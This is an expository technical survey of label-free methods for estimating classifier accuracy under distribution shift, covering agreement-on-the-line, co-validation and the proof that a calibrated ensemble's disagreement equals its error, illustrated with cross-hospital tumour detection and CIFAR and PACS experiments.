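# Agreement-on-the-line and disagreement-based prediction of out-of-distribution accuracy

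## Estimating accuracy without labels

Disagreement-based methods estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and the input's correct class is its label. The methods compare the predictions of two or more classifiers on the same unlabelled inputs and use how often the predictions match to infer how often they are correct. Agreement-on-the-line, a regularity that Baek, Jiang and colleagues described in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), makes this possible in many cases where the new data differ from the training data.

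*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, includes Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting cancer in slides of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Models classify patches of 96 by 96 pixels as tumour or no tumour. Standard models averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the hospitals in their training data, but 70.3% on patches from a hospital they had never seen. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and photograph tissue, and earlier work on similar datasets suggests that staining is the main difference.

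The size of the drop in accuracy is hard to predict. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained one network on patches from three of the five hospitals. Its accuracy was 96.6% on new patches from those three, 78.7% at one unseen hospital and 67.3% at the other.

The new hospital has many images, but a pathologist has to look at each one before it has a label. Radiology has the same bottleneck. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* reports that monitoring AI products in radiology still relies on comparing their outputs with labels that radiologists laboriously produce by hand. The hospital could estimate the model's accuracy by labelling a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 740 labelled images are enough to put the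 measured accuracy within five percentage points of the true one with 95% probability. A hospital can do this once, but repeating it for every site, new scanner and model update is much harder, and this repeated labelling is the main reason for wanting an estimate that needs no labels.

### Terms

Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Data from a different but related source are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the change from one source to the other is a distribution shift. In the example, data from the three training hospitals are ID and data from the new hospital are OOD.

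The accuracy of a model $h$ is the share of inputs on which its answer matches the label, and its error is the remaining share. The agreement rate of two models $h$ and $h'$ is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(h) = P[h(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{Agr}(h,h') = P[h(x) = h'(x)].$$

The disagreement rate is one minus the agreement rate. The second formula does not contain the label $y$, so anyone with two models and unlabelled images can estimate agreement by counting how often the models' predictions match.

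Researchers often train several models for one task and combine them into an ensemble. The ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of members that predict it. If seven of ten networks answer tumour, the confidence in tumour is 0.7. An ensemble is calibrated when answers with confidence $q$ are right a fraction $q$ of the time, so that among images on which seven of the ten networks answer tumour, 70% contain one. Calibration depends on both the ensemble and the data, so the same ten networks may be calibrated at the training hospitals but not at the new one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that deep networks usually lose calibration under such a shift.

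### What agreement alone can establish

When two models give the same answer, either both are right or both have made the same mistake:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(h,h') = P[\text{both right}] + P[\text{both give the same wrong answer}].$$

Counting matches gives the sum, and only labels can separate its two parts.

Suppose each of two models is right on 80 of 100 images. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 20 images, they agree on all 100. If they are wrong on entirely different images, they disagree on 40 and agree on 60. Their agreement can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

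One firm conclusion does follow. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors, and their average error is at least half the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 40% of the images, they are wrong on at least 20% on average, whatever the data. Writing $D$ for the disagreement rate, $S$ for the share of inputs on which both give the same wrong answer and $V$ for the share on which both are wrong in different ways, the exact relation is

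$$\text{average error} = \frac{D}{2} + S + \frac{V}{2}.$$

With two classes, $V$ is zero, and the only difficulty is $S$, the shared mistakes, which can't be told apart from shared successes without labels. Heavy disagreement therefore proves that at least one model makes many mistakes, but models that agree perfectly can have any accuracy.

Two models with the same error can disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) observed in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two networks trained the same way tend to disagree at a rate about equal to their error, near the middle of this range. They call this the generalization disagreement equality.

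An assumption about $S$ lets us estimate accuracy from agreement. Suppose there are two classes, both models have accuracy $a$, and their mistakes are independent. Then agreement is $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. An agreement rate of 68% gives $a$ = 80% or $a$ = 20%, and if we also assume that the models beat chance, the answer is 80%. As Baek and colleagues recount, Jaffe and colleagues built an estimator on these two assumptions. Independence is a poor assumption for networks trained on the same slides, since a stain that misleads one will often mislead the other. If two models with 80% accuracy share half their mistakes, they agree on 80% of the images, and the formula overestimates their accuracy at about 89%, which in a hospital is the dangerous direction of error.

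More models give more information, but much of it is not about agreement. With $N$ models and $R$ classes, there are $R^N$ possible patterns of answers, and only $R$ of them are unanimous. For three models and two classes, that is two patterns in eight. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) credits Platanios with the first equations relating agreement rates to error rates, but argues that agreement is neither sufficient nor very useful for monitoring classifiers. This is fair when agreement on one unlabelled dataset is the only information available, but it does not apply to methods that first study the same models on labelled ID data.

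### Why every estimate rests on an assumption

Using every pattern of answers would not remove the difficulty either. For a given set of images from the new hospital and a given set of models, the answers are fixed, and so are all agreement rates and ensemble confidences, but the labels can still vary. Suppose two models sort 100 images into two classes and agree on 80. On each of the 20 where they disagree, exactly one model is right, which contributes 10 points to their average accuracy. On the other 80, both could be right, for an average accuracy of 90%, or both wrong, for an average of 10%, and their answers would be the same in either case.

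A theorem in *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) extends the point to any number of models and any rule for combining their answers. It assumes that the models receive each input through a shared representation and that the truth affects their answers only through that representation. Changing how the truth depends on the representation then leaves the distribution of the models' outputs unchanged, but can move the accuracy of the combined answer anywhere within an interval. This interval is 0 to 1 when the representation determines the combined answer.

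Labelled ID data help estimate OOD accuracy only under assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Garg and colleagues prove that even with complete knowledge of the labelled ID distribution and the OOD input distribution, which no one has in practice, the OOD accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible relation between OOD inputs and labels. In general, finding the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the OOD data.

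Two common assumptions do single out such a relation. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under label shift, the frequency of classes changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Reweighting the ID data gives a correct estimate under either assumption, but the two estimates can differ. Suppose half the patches at the training hospitals contain tumour, and 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal ones look dark. A classifier that predicts tumour for every dark patch is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 72% of patches look dark. Under covariate shift, a dark patch still has a 75% chance of containing tumour and a pale one a 12.5% chance, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 78.5%. Under label shift, tumours now make up 70% of patches, and its accuracy rises to 84%. The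 same unlabelled images are consistent with both results. Garg and colleagues make this argument with two overlapping bell curves and conclude that no single method can be right in both situations.

More unlabelled data does not remove this limit, and a related limit holds even without distribution shift. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that checking a model's inaccuracy requires at least as many labelled points as the VC dimension of the class of functions in question, a measure of how flexible that class is, however many unlabelled points are available.

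Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the shift or about the models. That assumption should hold often in practice, and ideally users can check it without labels.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) plotted the OOD accuracy of models trained on the same dataset against their accuracy on fresh ID data. It covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel machines to modern neural networks. On many real shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line usually lay below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy under the shift, but they lost it in a regular way. Older theory only bounded the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. That bound loosens as the two distributions move apart, and it does not predict any trend in the accuracies it allows.

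The lines are straightest after probit scaling of both axes. The probit of a rate is the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) below which that share of the area lies. An accuracy of 95% becomes 1.645, because 95% of the area lies below 1.645; 80% becomes 0.84 and 50% becomes 0. The scaling stretches the region near 100%, so that the step from 95% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 75%. The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scaled OOD accuracies that the line explains, with 1 for a perfect fit. These are some of the values that Miller and colleagues report:

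| Training data | OOD data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another image collection | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test photos under artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (large photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
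| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife cameras) | cameras at new places | 0.881 pretrained on ImageNet; 0.536 from scratch | 66; 63 |

They also varied model size, regularization and training length on the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, and cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size. These changes affected accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line (R² of 0.99 in each experiment). Pretraining on other data sometimes didn't change the line, as with the satellite images, and sometimes produced a different one, as with the wildlife cameras.

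Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line must appear, and it also explains the probit. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud of spread $\sigma$ around $\mu y$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the area under the normal curve, so its probit-scaled accuracy is just $\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$. Now let the shift replace $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, with $\Delta$ a random direction, and $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting gives

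$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In $d$ dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, leaving a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The argument requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier and the Gaussian cloud to keep its shape. Real photographs are not Gaussian clouds, but a test based on the second condition came out as predicted. R² was only 0.44 when ordinary Gaussian noise was added to the CIFAR-10 photos, and rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photos.

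Tumour detection is one of the exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new hospital, and the spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs.

Where the line holds, the best model on ID data will also be close to the best on OOD data, so the line is useful for choosing between models. Predicting the OOD accuracy itself also requires the slope and intercept, which change with the shift. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Baek and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 on CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, and a slope of 0.762 and an intercept of −0.289 on photos with artificial snow. A model with 95% ID accuracy should score about 88% by the first line (1.645 × 0.842 − 0.216 = 1.17, the probit of 88%) and about 83% by the second. Fitting either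 line requires OOD labels to measure the accuracies of many models, and anyone with those labels could measure the accuracy of the model in question directly. Checking whether the points lie on a line takes the same labels. Agreement rates can be computed without labels, and Baek and colleagues found that where the accuracies of neural networks fall on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of those networks fall on nearly the same one.

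## Experiments on pairs of networks trained alike

Before anyone compared agreement rates across a distribution shift, researchers trained the same kind of classifier twice and counted how often the two disagreed on new data from the same source.

### Co-validation

In *Co-Validation* (2004), Madani, Pennock and Flake proposed the experiment as a way to check classifiers when labels are scarce and unlabelled data are plentiful, as is common in text classification. Their tasks had two classes, such as posts about baseball and posts about hockey. They split the labelled examples at random into two halves, trained a support vector machine (a classifier trained to separate the classes by a wide margin) on each half, and counted how often the two machines classified unlabelled examples differently. They repeated the split thirty times and averaged the results.

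Their analysis starts from a single input $x$. Let $e_x$ be the probability that a newly trained classifier gets it wrong. With two classes, two independently trained classifiers disagree on $x$ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$. Averaging over inputs, with $e$ for the expected error and $d$ for the expected disagreement rate, gives

$$d = 2e - 2\,\mathrm{E}[e_x^2].$$

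The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so $d \le 2e(1-e)$, and therefore

$$e \ge \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

A disagreement rate of 32% thus implies an expected error of at least 20%, a tighter bound than the 16% from halving the disagreement rate. The error equals this lower bound only if every input is equally hard, which amounts to the independence assumption in Jaffe and colleagues' estimator. There is no useful upper bound, since a learner that always outputs the same class never disagrees with itself. To guard against such learners, Madani and colleagues used the larger of the lower bound and the training error as their estimate.

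With randomly drawn training sets, this estimate was too low on every dataset, and cross-validation (training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest) did better. Under active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly selects the example it is least certain about for labelling, cross-validation overestimated the error because the labelled examples are harder than the data in general. Disagreement on ordinary unlabelled data was then much closer to the true error on every dataset.

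They also used the estimate to choose among twenty support vector machines of differing flexibility. In 26 active-learning experiments, it picked a better machine than two-fold cross-validation 16 times and a worse one 5 times, with 5 ties. Disagreement did better because the labelled data no longer resembled the data the classifier would be used on, while the unlabelled data still did.

### Separate training sets

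Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, used the disagreement rate itself as an estimate of test error and found that the two are nearly equal. They worked mainly with interpolating classifiers, which fit their training data with no errors, as large neural networks commonly do.

They started from an observation about label noise. They sorted the CIFAR-10 photos into animals and objects, relabelled a random 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a network until it fitted every label, including the false ones. On new photos, the network classified about 30% of the cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. Its predictions on new data therefore had roughly the same distribution as the training labels, although it could not predict which particular cats would have been mislabelled.

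If a network's answers are distributed like labels, a second network's answers can stand in for the labels when we score the first. Replacing $y$ by $f_2(x)$ turns accuracy into agreement:

$$P[f_1(x) = y] \approx P[f_1(x) = f_2(x)],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ come from the same training procedure applied to two separate datasets of the same size. Nakkiran and Bansal call this the agreement property. It is a conjecture about certain classifiers and datasets, and they do not claim to know exactly which.

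Under the agreement property, two classifiers that are each right on half the inputs of a ten-class problem agree on about half of the inputs. Two natural guesses about their mistakes give different rates. The classifiers would agree on only about 28% of inputs if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, and on far more than half if their mistakes were strongly correlated because the same inputs were hard for both.

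Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of ResNet18s, which are standard 18-layer image networks, on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with up to 25,000 images per network. They did the same with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, on CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of clothing. For decision trees, which classify by a series of tests on individual features, they used 92 tasks from a public collection of tabular data. In each task they trained two trees, each on a separate 40% of the examples, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The property held approximately in all these experiments, including for classifiers with high error, though some of the kernel results deviated slightly.

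This also explains the shortfall that Madani and colleagues reported. At low rates their lower bound is about half the disagreement rate, so if disagreement is close to the error, the bound falls well below the error.

Nakkiran and Bansal could prove the property only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its accuracy is the probability that a test input and its nearest training example have the same label. Its agreement rate is the probability that the test input's nearest neighbours in two training sets have the same label. If both kinds of pair have the same distribution, the two probabilities are equal. They left the mechanism in networks as an open problem.

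### The same training set

The agreement property requires the second network to have its own labelled training set. If the supply of labels is fixed, it has to be split, and each network trains on half the data and is usually worse than the network one wanted to evaluate. Jiang and colleagues asked what happens when both networks train on the same examples and differ only in the randomness of training.

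Two networks that fit the same images perfectly should share more mistakes than two networks with no training images in common, so one would expect them to disagree too rarely for the estimate to work.

Neural networks start from random weights and process the training data in small batches in a random order. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks in four ways to separate these sources of randomness. In the first, the two networks had different initial weights but the same data in the same order. In the second, they had the same initial weights and data but a different order. In the third, they had the same initial weights but separate halves of the training data. In the fourth, both the initial weights and the data differed. The two networks in a pair otherwise shared all their settings. Across pairs, the researchers varied the network width, learning rate, batch size, weight decay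 (a penalty on large weights) and whether they used augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

The table gives their averages over 100 ResNet18s, each trained on 10,000 images.

| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
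| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Disagreement exceeds error by one to two percentage points when the two networks have separate training data. It falls when they share training data, as expected, but by surprisingly little. On CIFAR-10 it is then about three points below the error, so a user would estimate about 69% accuracy for a network whose accuracy is 66%. On CIFAR-100 the gap is about nine points, and the estimate for a network with 32% accuracy would be about 41%. These estimates are too high but still informative, though "equality" is a generous description of the same-data results on CIFAR-100.

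Across all settings tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photos of house numbers), the error was typically between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate when the two networks were trained on different data, and between 1 and 1.3 times when they were trained on the same data. Convolutional networks of another design gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

Disagreement also followed small changes in error from one setting to the next. For the ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, R² between disagreement and error was 0.998 when only the training data differed and 0.941 when only the data order differed. Some of this fit comes from the contrast between networks trained with and without augmentation. Among the networks trained without it, R² was 0.728 when only the order differed. Disagreement is therefore better at separating settings that are far apart than at ranking close ones, at least when data order, the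 weakest source of randomness, is the only difference.

Jiang and colleagues also trained ResNet18s on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, where errors reach 50 to 60%. The error stayed within about 10% of the disagreement rate when the two networks had different training data and within about 30% when they had the same data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify very well, fully connected networks trained on the whole dataset deviated more from equality between error and disagreement, and cutting the training set to 2,000 images restored it.

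It isn't obvious why reshuffling the data should work nearly as well as replacing them. Jiang and colleagues find it more promising that different initial weights lead networks to rely on different features of the same images, an idea they take from Allen-Zhu and Li but did not test. They reject another possible explanation, that two orderings begin with different images, so the networks at first behave as if they had separate datasets, and these early steps largely determine where training ends. They reject it because two networks that process the same images in the same order, from different initial weights, disagree about as much as networks trained on different orderings.

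A single pair is often enough for a rough estimate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with different initial weights and no augmentation, the gap between error and disagreement averaged 11.2% of their mean for one pair and 3.4% after averaging over four pairs. At an error of 30%, these gaps are roughly three percentage points and one percentage point.

### Easy and hard inputs

The simplest explanation for the equality is that every input is either easy, so that every network classifies it correctly, or hard, so that every network guesses at random. On an easy input, error and disagreement are both zero. With $K$ classes, a network's guess on a hard input matches the label with probability $1/K$ and matches another network's guess with the same probability, so error and disagreement are both $(K-1)/K$. The equality then holds for each input, and so also on average.

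Nakkiran and Bansal tested the hypothesis by training 100 ResNet18s on random sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording, for each test image, the share of networks that classified it correctly. These shares would cluster at 100% and 10% if the hypothesis were true, but they did not. Jiang and colleagues found the same in their networks.

The equality could still hold for each input for some other reason, so Nakkiran and Bansal tested this. They trained 5,000 pairs of kernel machines, each machine on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and estimated for every test image the probability that a machine is right and the probability that two machines agree. The averages of these two probabilities over all test images differed by 0.008, but the average absolute difference for an individual image was 0.133. The machines agreed much more often than they were right on some images and much less often on others,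 and these differences almost cancelled in the overall average.

The two-class formula from 2004 helps to explain what has to cancel. For a single input, the disagreement minus the error is

$$2e_x(1-e_x) - e_x = e_x(1-2e_x).$$

The disagreement rate minus the error rate is positive for inputs that most networks get right and negative for inputs that most get wrong. Suppose 10% of networks misclassify an image. Two networks then disagree on it 18% of the time, which is 8 points above the error rate. If 90% of networks misclassify another image, two networks also disagree on it 18% of the time, but this is 72 points below the error rate. Over nine images of the first kind and one of the second, these differences cancel, and both rates average 18%.

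In such a collection, on images where 90% of the networks give the same answer, that answer is right 90% of the time, so the ensemble is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds whenever an ensemble is calibrated.

Disagreement matches error only in total, so it is a poor guide to individual inputs. In the example, the image that nearly every network gets right and the one that nearly every network gets wrong have the same disagreement rate. A hospital could use the rate to estimate how many of its slides a model misreads, but not to find which ones.

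### Four styles of picture

All the results so far concern new data from the same source as the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal warned that their property degrades on other data and is therefore less helpful for estimating OOD error. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of pictures in seven classes and four styles (photos, art, cartoons and sketches). They trained five pairs of ResNet50s, which are larger relatives of ResNet18, on each style and tested each pair on all four. The two networks in a pair trained on the same 80% of the pictures of that style. Some pairs started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The networks in a pretrained pair differ only in the initial weights of their last layer, the data order and the augmentation, so there is less randomness between them than in a pair started from random weights.

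The table gives error and then disagreement, in percent, for the pretrained networks.

| Trained on | Tested on photos | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 2.5 / 3.2 | 33.2 / 26.5 | **67.2 / 21.0** | **71.8 / 25.0** |
| Art | 5.1 / 5.9 | 5.2 / 6.9 | 32.3 / 25.2 | 38.7 / 36.4 |
| Cartoons | 13.6 / 13.3 | 25.6 / 25.3 | 3.0 / 3.8 | 26.7 / 24.0 |
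| Sketches | **52.0 / 29.1** | 51.9 / 41.4 | 30.6 / 25.6 | 4.4 / 4.6 |

In many of the shifted pairs, the disagreement rate was close to the error. Networks trained on cartoons had an error of 25.6% on art and a disagreement rate of 25.3%, even though the shift had raised their error more than eightfold. The two rates were often closer for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, who had expected pretraining to push both networks towards the same features, so that they would rarely disagree.

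They list three failures, which the table shows in bold: photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos. They count the other pairs as approximate successes, although the gap from sketches to art is still about ten points. For networks trained on photos, disagreement predicted about 79% accuracy on cartoons, but the actual accuracy was 33%. The disagreement rate also ranked cartoons and art in the wrong order, because these networks disagreed less on cartoons than on art but made twice as many mistakes on cartoons.

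When the test pictures had the same style as the training pictures, disagreement was slightly higher than error in all four cases. When the style changed, it was lower than error in eleven of twelve cases, which suggests that the networks share more of their mistakes under a shift. The size of this gap can't be determined from the disagreement rate alone. On sketches, networks trained on cartoons had 24.0% disagreement and 26.7% error, while those trained on photos had 25.0% disagreement and 71.8% error.

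## The proof that a calibrated ensemble's disagreement equals its error

Jiang and colleagues state the equality for a training procedure, not for one pair of networks. Take a procedure with some randomness in it, such as the initial weights, the order of the data or the choice of training set, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the classifiers from two independent runs. The procedure satisfies the generalization disagreement equality (GDE) on a distribution of labelled inputs $(X, Y)$ if

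$$\mathrm{E}_{h,h'}\big[P(h(X) \ne h'(X))\big] = \mathrm{E}_{h}\big[P(h(X) \ne Y)\big].$$

The left side averages the disagreement rate over all pairs of runs, and the right side averages the error over all runs. The equality can therefore hold even if a particular pair deviates from it.

The proof uses an idealized ensemble of every classifier the procedure could produce, each weighted by how often the procedure produces it. The ensemble's confidence in class $k$ on input $x$ is the probability that a random run predicts $k$:

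$$\tilde h_k(x) = P_h(h(x) = k).$$

A hundred actual runs give an estimate of this number. Each run contributes one class without a probability, so the ensemble is uncertain only where its members disagree.

### Two classes, one confidence level at a time

On some tissue patches, 90% of the networks answer tumour and 10% answer normal. As in the earlier example of ten images, two random networks disagree on each of these patches with probability 0.18, whether the patch is actually tumour or normal.

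The error does depend on what the patches contain. If 90% of them contain tumour, the ensemble is calibrated at this level and its error is also 0.18, as it was for those ten images.

The same argument works for any confidence, not just 0.9. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the patches with confidence $q$ in tumour contain tumour. On these patches, two random networks disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. A random network is wrong with probability $1-q$ on the tumour patches and $q$ on the normal ones, so its error is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which also equals $2q(1-q)$. Every patch has exactly one confidence level and the two rates match within each level, so they match over the whole dataset, which proves the result for two classes.

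The proof assumes much less than the easy-and-hard explanation, which requires the disagreement and error rates to match on every input. Here they match only on average over inputs at the same confidence level. If the ensemble is calibrated at that level, the labels have the same distribution as the answers of a randomly drawn network, so a network disagrees with a second network as often, on average, as it disagrees with the labels.

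The theorem equates disagreement with the average error of the individual networks. A majority vote would label all these patches tumour and be wrong on only 10% of them, so the disagreement rate overestimates the error a hospital would see if it deployed the vote.

Suppose that at a new hospital, 90% of the networks again answer tumour on some group of patches, but only 70% of those patches contain one. The disagreement rate is still 0.18, because it depends only on the networks' answers. The error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The ensemble is overconfident, and its disagreement rate underestimates the error by nearly half. If only half the patches contained tumour, the error would be 0.50 and the disagreement rate would still be 0.18.

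In general, if the confidence is $q$ and the true frequency is $p$, the difference at that level is

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (q-p)(2q-1).$$

For $q$ above one half, this is positive when the ensemble is overconfident ($p < q$) and negative when it is underconfident. If all the patches in the first example contained tumour, the error would be 0.10, and the disagreement rate would overestimate it.

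The seed-pair experiments fit this pattern. Networks with separate training data disagreed slightly more often than they erred, as members of a mildly underconfident ensemble would. Networks that shared training data disagreed less often than they erred, which suggests that sharing images leads them to agree on wrong answers. The pretrained networks tested on cartoons after training on photos, with 21% disagreement and 67% error, are an extreme case of overconfidence.

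### More than two classes

With many classes, calibration can be defined in several ways, not all of which imply the GDE. The most common measure in machine learning, the expected calibration error (ECE), considers only the class with the highest confidence on each input, so an ensemble can have zero ECE and still violate the GDE. Suppose an ensemble of three-way classifiers has confidence 0.6 in class A and 0.4 in class B on every input, and that the label is A 60% of the time and C the other 40%. The ECE is zero because the confidence in A matches how often the label is A, even though the label is never B. Two members disagree with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, but a member is right only when it predicts A and the label is A, so the error is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

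Jiang and colleagues therefore start from class-wise calibration, which covers every class:

$$P(Y = k \mid \tilde h_k(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q.$$

Among inputs on which the ensemble has confidence 0.4 in class B, 40% must be B, whether or not B is the top class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that this condition is still weaker than full multi-class calibration because it checks each class probability separately rather than the whole vector of probabilities together.

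Class-wise calibration is sufficient for the GDE, but the proof needs only an average of it over the classes. Define two quantities for each confidence value $q$:

$$w(q) = \sum_k p(\tilde h_k(X) = q), \qquad a(q) = \sum_k p(Y = k,\ \tilde h_k(X) = q).$$

Here $w(q)$ measures how often some class receives confidence $q$, counting an input once for each class that does, and $a(q)$ measures how often a class both receives confidence $q$ and is correct. The ensemble satisfies class-aggregated calibration if $a(q) = q\,w(q)$ for every $q$. If cat predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 70% of the time, dog predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 90% of the time, and the two are equally common, the ensemble fails class-wise calibration but can still satisfy the aggregated version.

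The general proof then takes a few lines. A random member is right on an input with probability $\tilde h_Y(X)$, the ensemble's confidence in the true class, so the expected error is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[1 - \tilde h_Y(X)\big] = \int_0^1 (1-q)\,a(q)\,dq.$$

Two random members disagree when the first answers $k$ and the second answers something else, for some $k$, so the expected disagreement is

$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_k \tilde h_k(X)\big(1 - \tilde h_k(X)\big)\Big] = \int_0^1 (1-q)\,q\,w(q)\,dq.$$

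If $a(q) = q\,w(q)$, the two integrals are identical.

As long as the ensemble is calibrated on the test data, the theorem holds for any kind of classifier and any source of randomness, even if the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) reaches the GDE from the decomposition of squared error into bias and variance. Write each prediction and each label as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. The average squared distance between a member's prediction and the label is then twice the error, since each mistake contributes 2. The variance of the members around their mean equals the expected disagreement. Because squared error is squared bias plus variance,

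$$2 \times \text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{disagreement},$$

and error equals disagreement exactly when the squared bias equals the variance. In the group of patches with 90% confidence and 90% tumours, both are 0.18. With only 70% tumours the variance is still 0.18, but the squared bias is 0.50. The variance is a matter of the networks' answers alone, while the bias depends on the labels, and calibration is what ties the two together.

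### How far the equality can fail

Real ensembles are never perfectly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues measure the deviation with the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE):

$$\mathrm{CACE} = \int_0^1 \big|\,a(q) - q\,w(q)\,\big|\,dq.$$

For any training procedure, the expected error and the expected disagreement differ by at most the CACE. The proof subtracts one of the integrals above from the other and bounds the result using $1-q \le 1$. In the example with 70% tumours, the ensemble is off by 0.2 at confidence 0.9 (for tumour) and by 0.2 at confidence 0.1 (for normal), so the CACE is 0.4, while the gap between error and disagreement is 0.16.

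To estimate the CACE, they sorted the confidences of all classes into ten bins and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of cases in which the class was correct. This requires the labels of the test images. The table gives their results for ResNet18s trained on 10,000 images. The gap is the difference between average error and average disagreement.

| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10 gap | CACE, 100 networks | CACE, 5 networks | CACE, 2 networks | CIFAR-100 gap | CACE, 100 networks |
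|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.206 | 0.424 | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Training data | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.224 | 0.441 | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| Initial weights | 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.278 | 0.450 | 0.087 | 0.382 |
| Order of the data | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.278 | 0.459 | 0.091 | 0.393 |

With 100 networks, the CACE is larger in the settings where the gap between disagreement and error is larger, as expected if miscalibration causes the gap. On CIFAR-10, the CACE is 0.044 and the gap is 0.012 when everything differs. When only the initial weights or the data order differ, the CACE is about 0.10 and the gap is about 0.03. Calibration curves for five randomly chosen classes were much more erratic than the aggregated curve, which suggests that over- and underconfidence in different classes partly cancel.

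The CACE is a loose bound, however. It is three to four times the gap between disagreement and error on CIFAR-10, and four to nine times the gap on CIFAR-100. A disagreement rate of 34.8% and a CACE of 0.044 imply only that the error is between about 30% and 39%. For the CIFAR-100 networks that differ only in data order, the same calculation gives a range of about 20% to 98%.

Much of the looseness comes from the absolute value. Overconfidence at one level and underconfidence at another add up in the CACE but cancel in the gap. The pretrained networks trained on cartoons and tested on art had a CACE of 0.11 and a gap of 0.002. From photos to cartoons, the CACE was 1.07 and the gap was 0.46. These ensembles had only ten members, which inflates the CACE somewhat.

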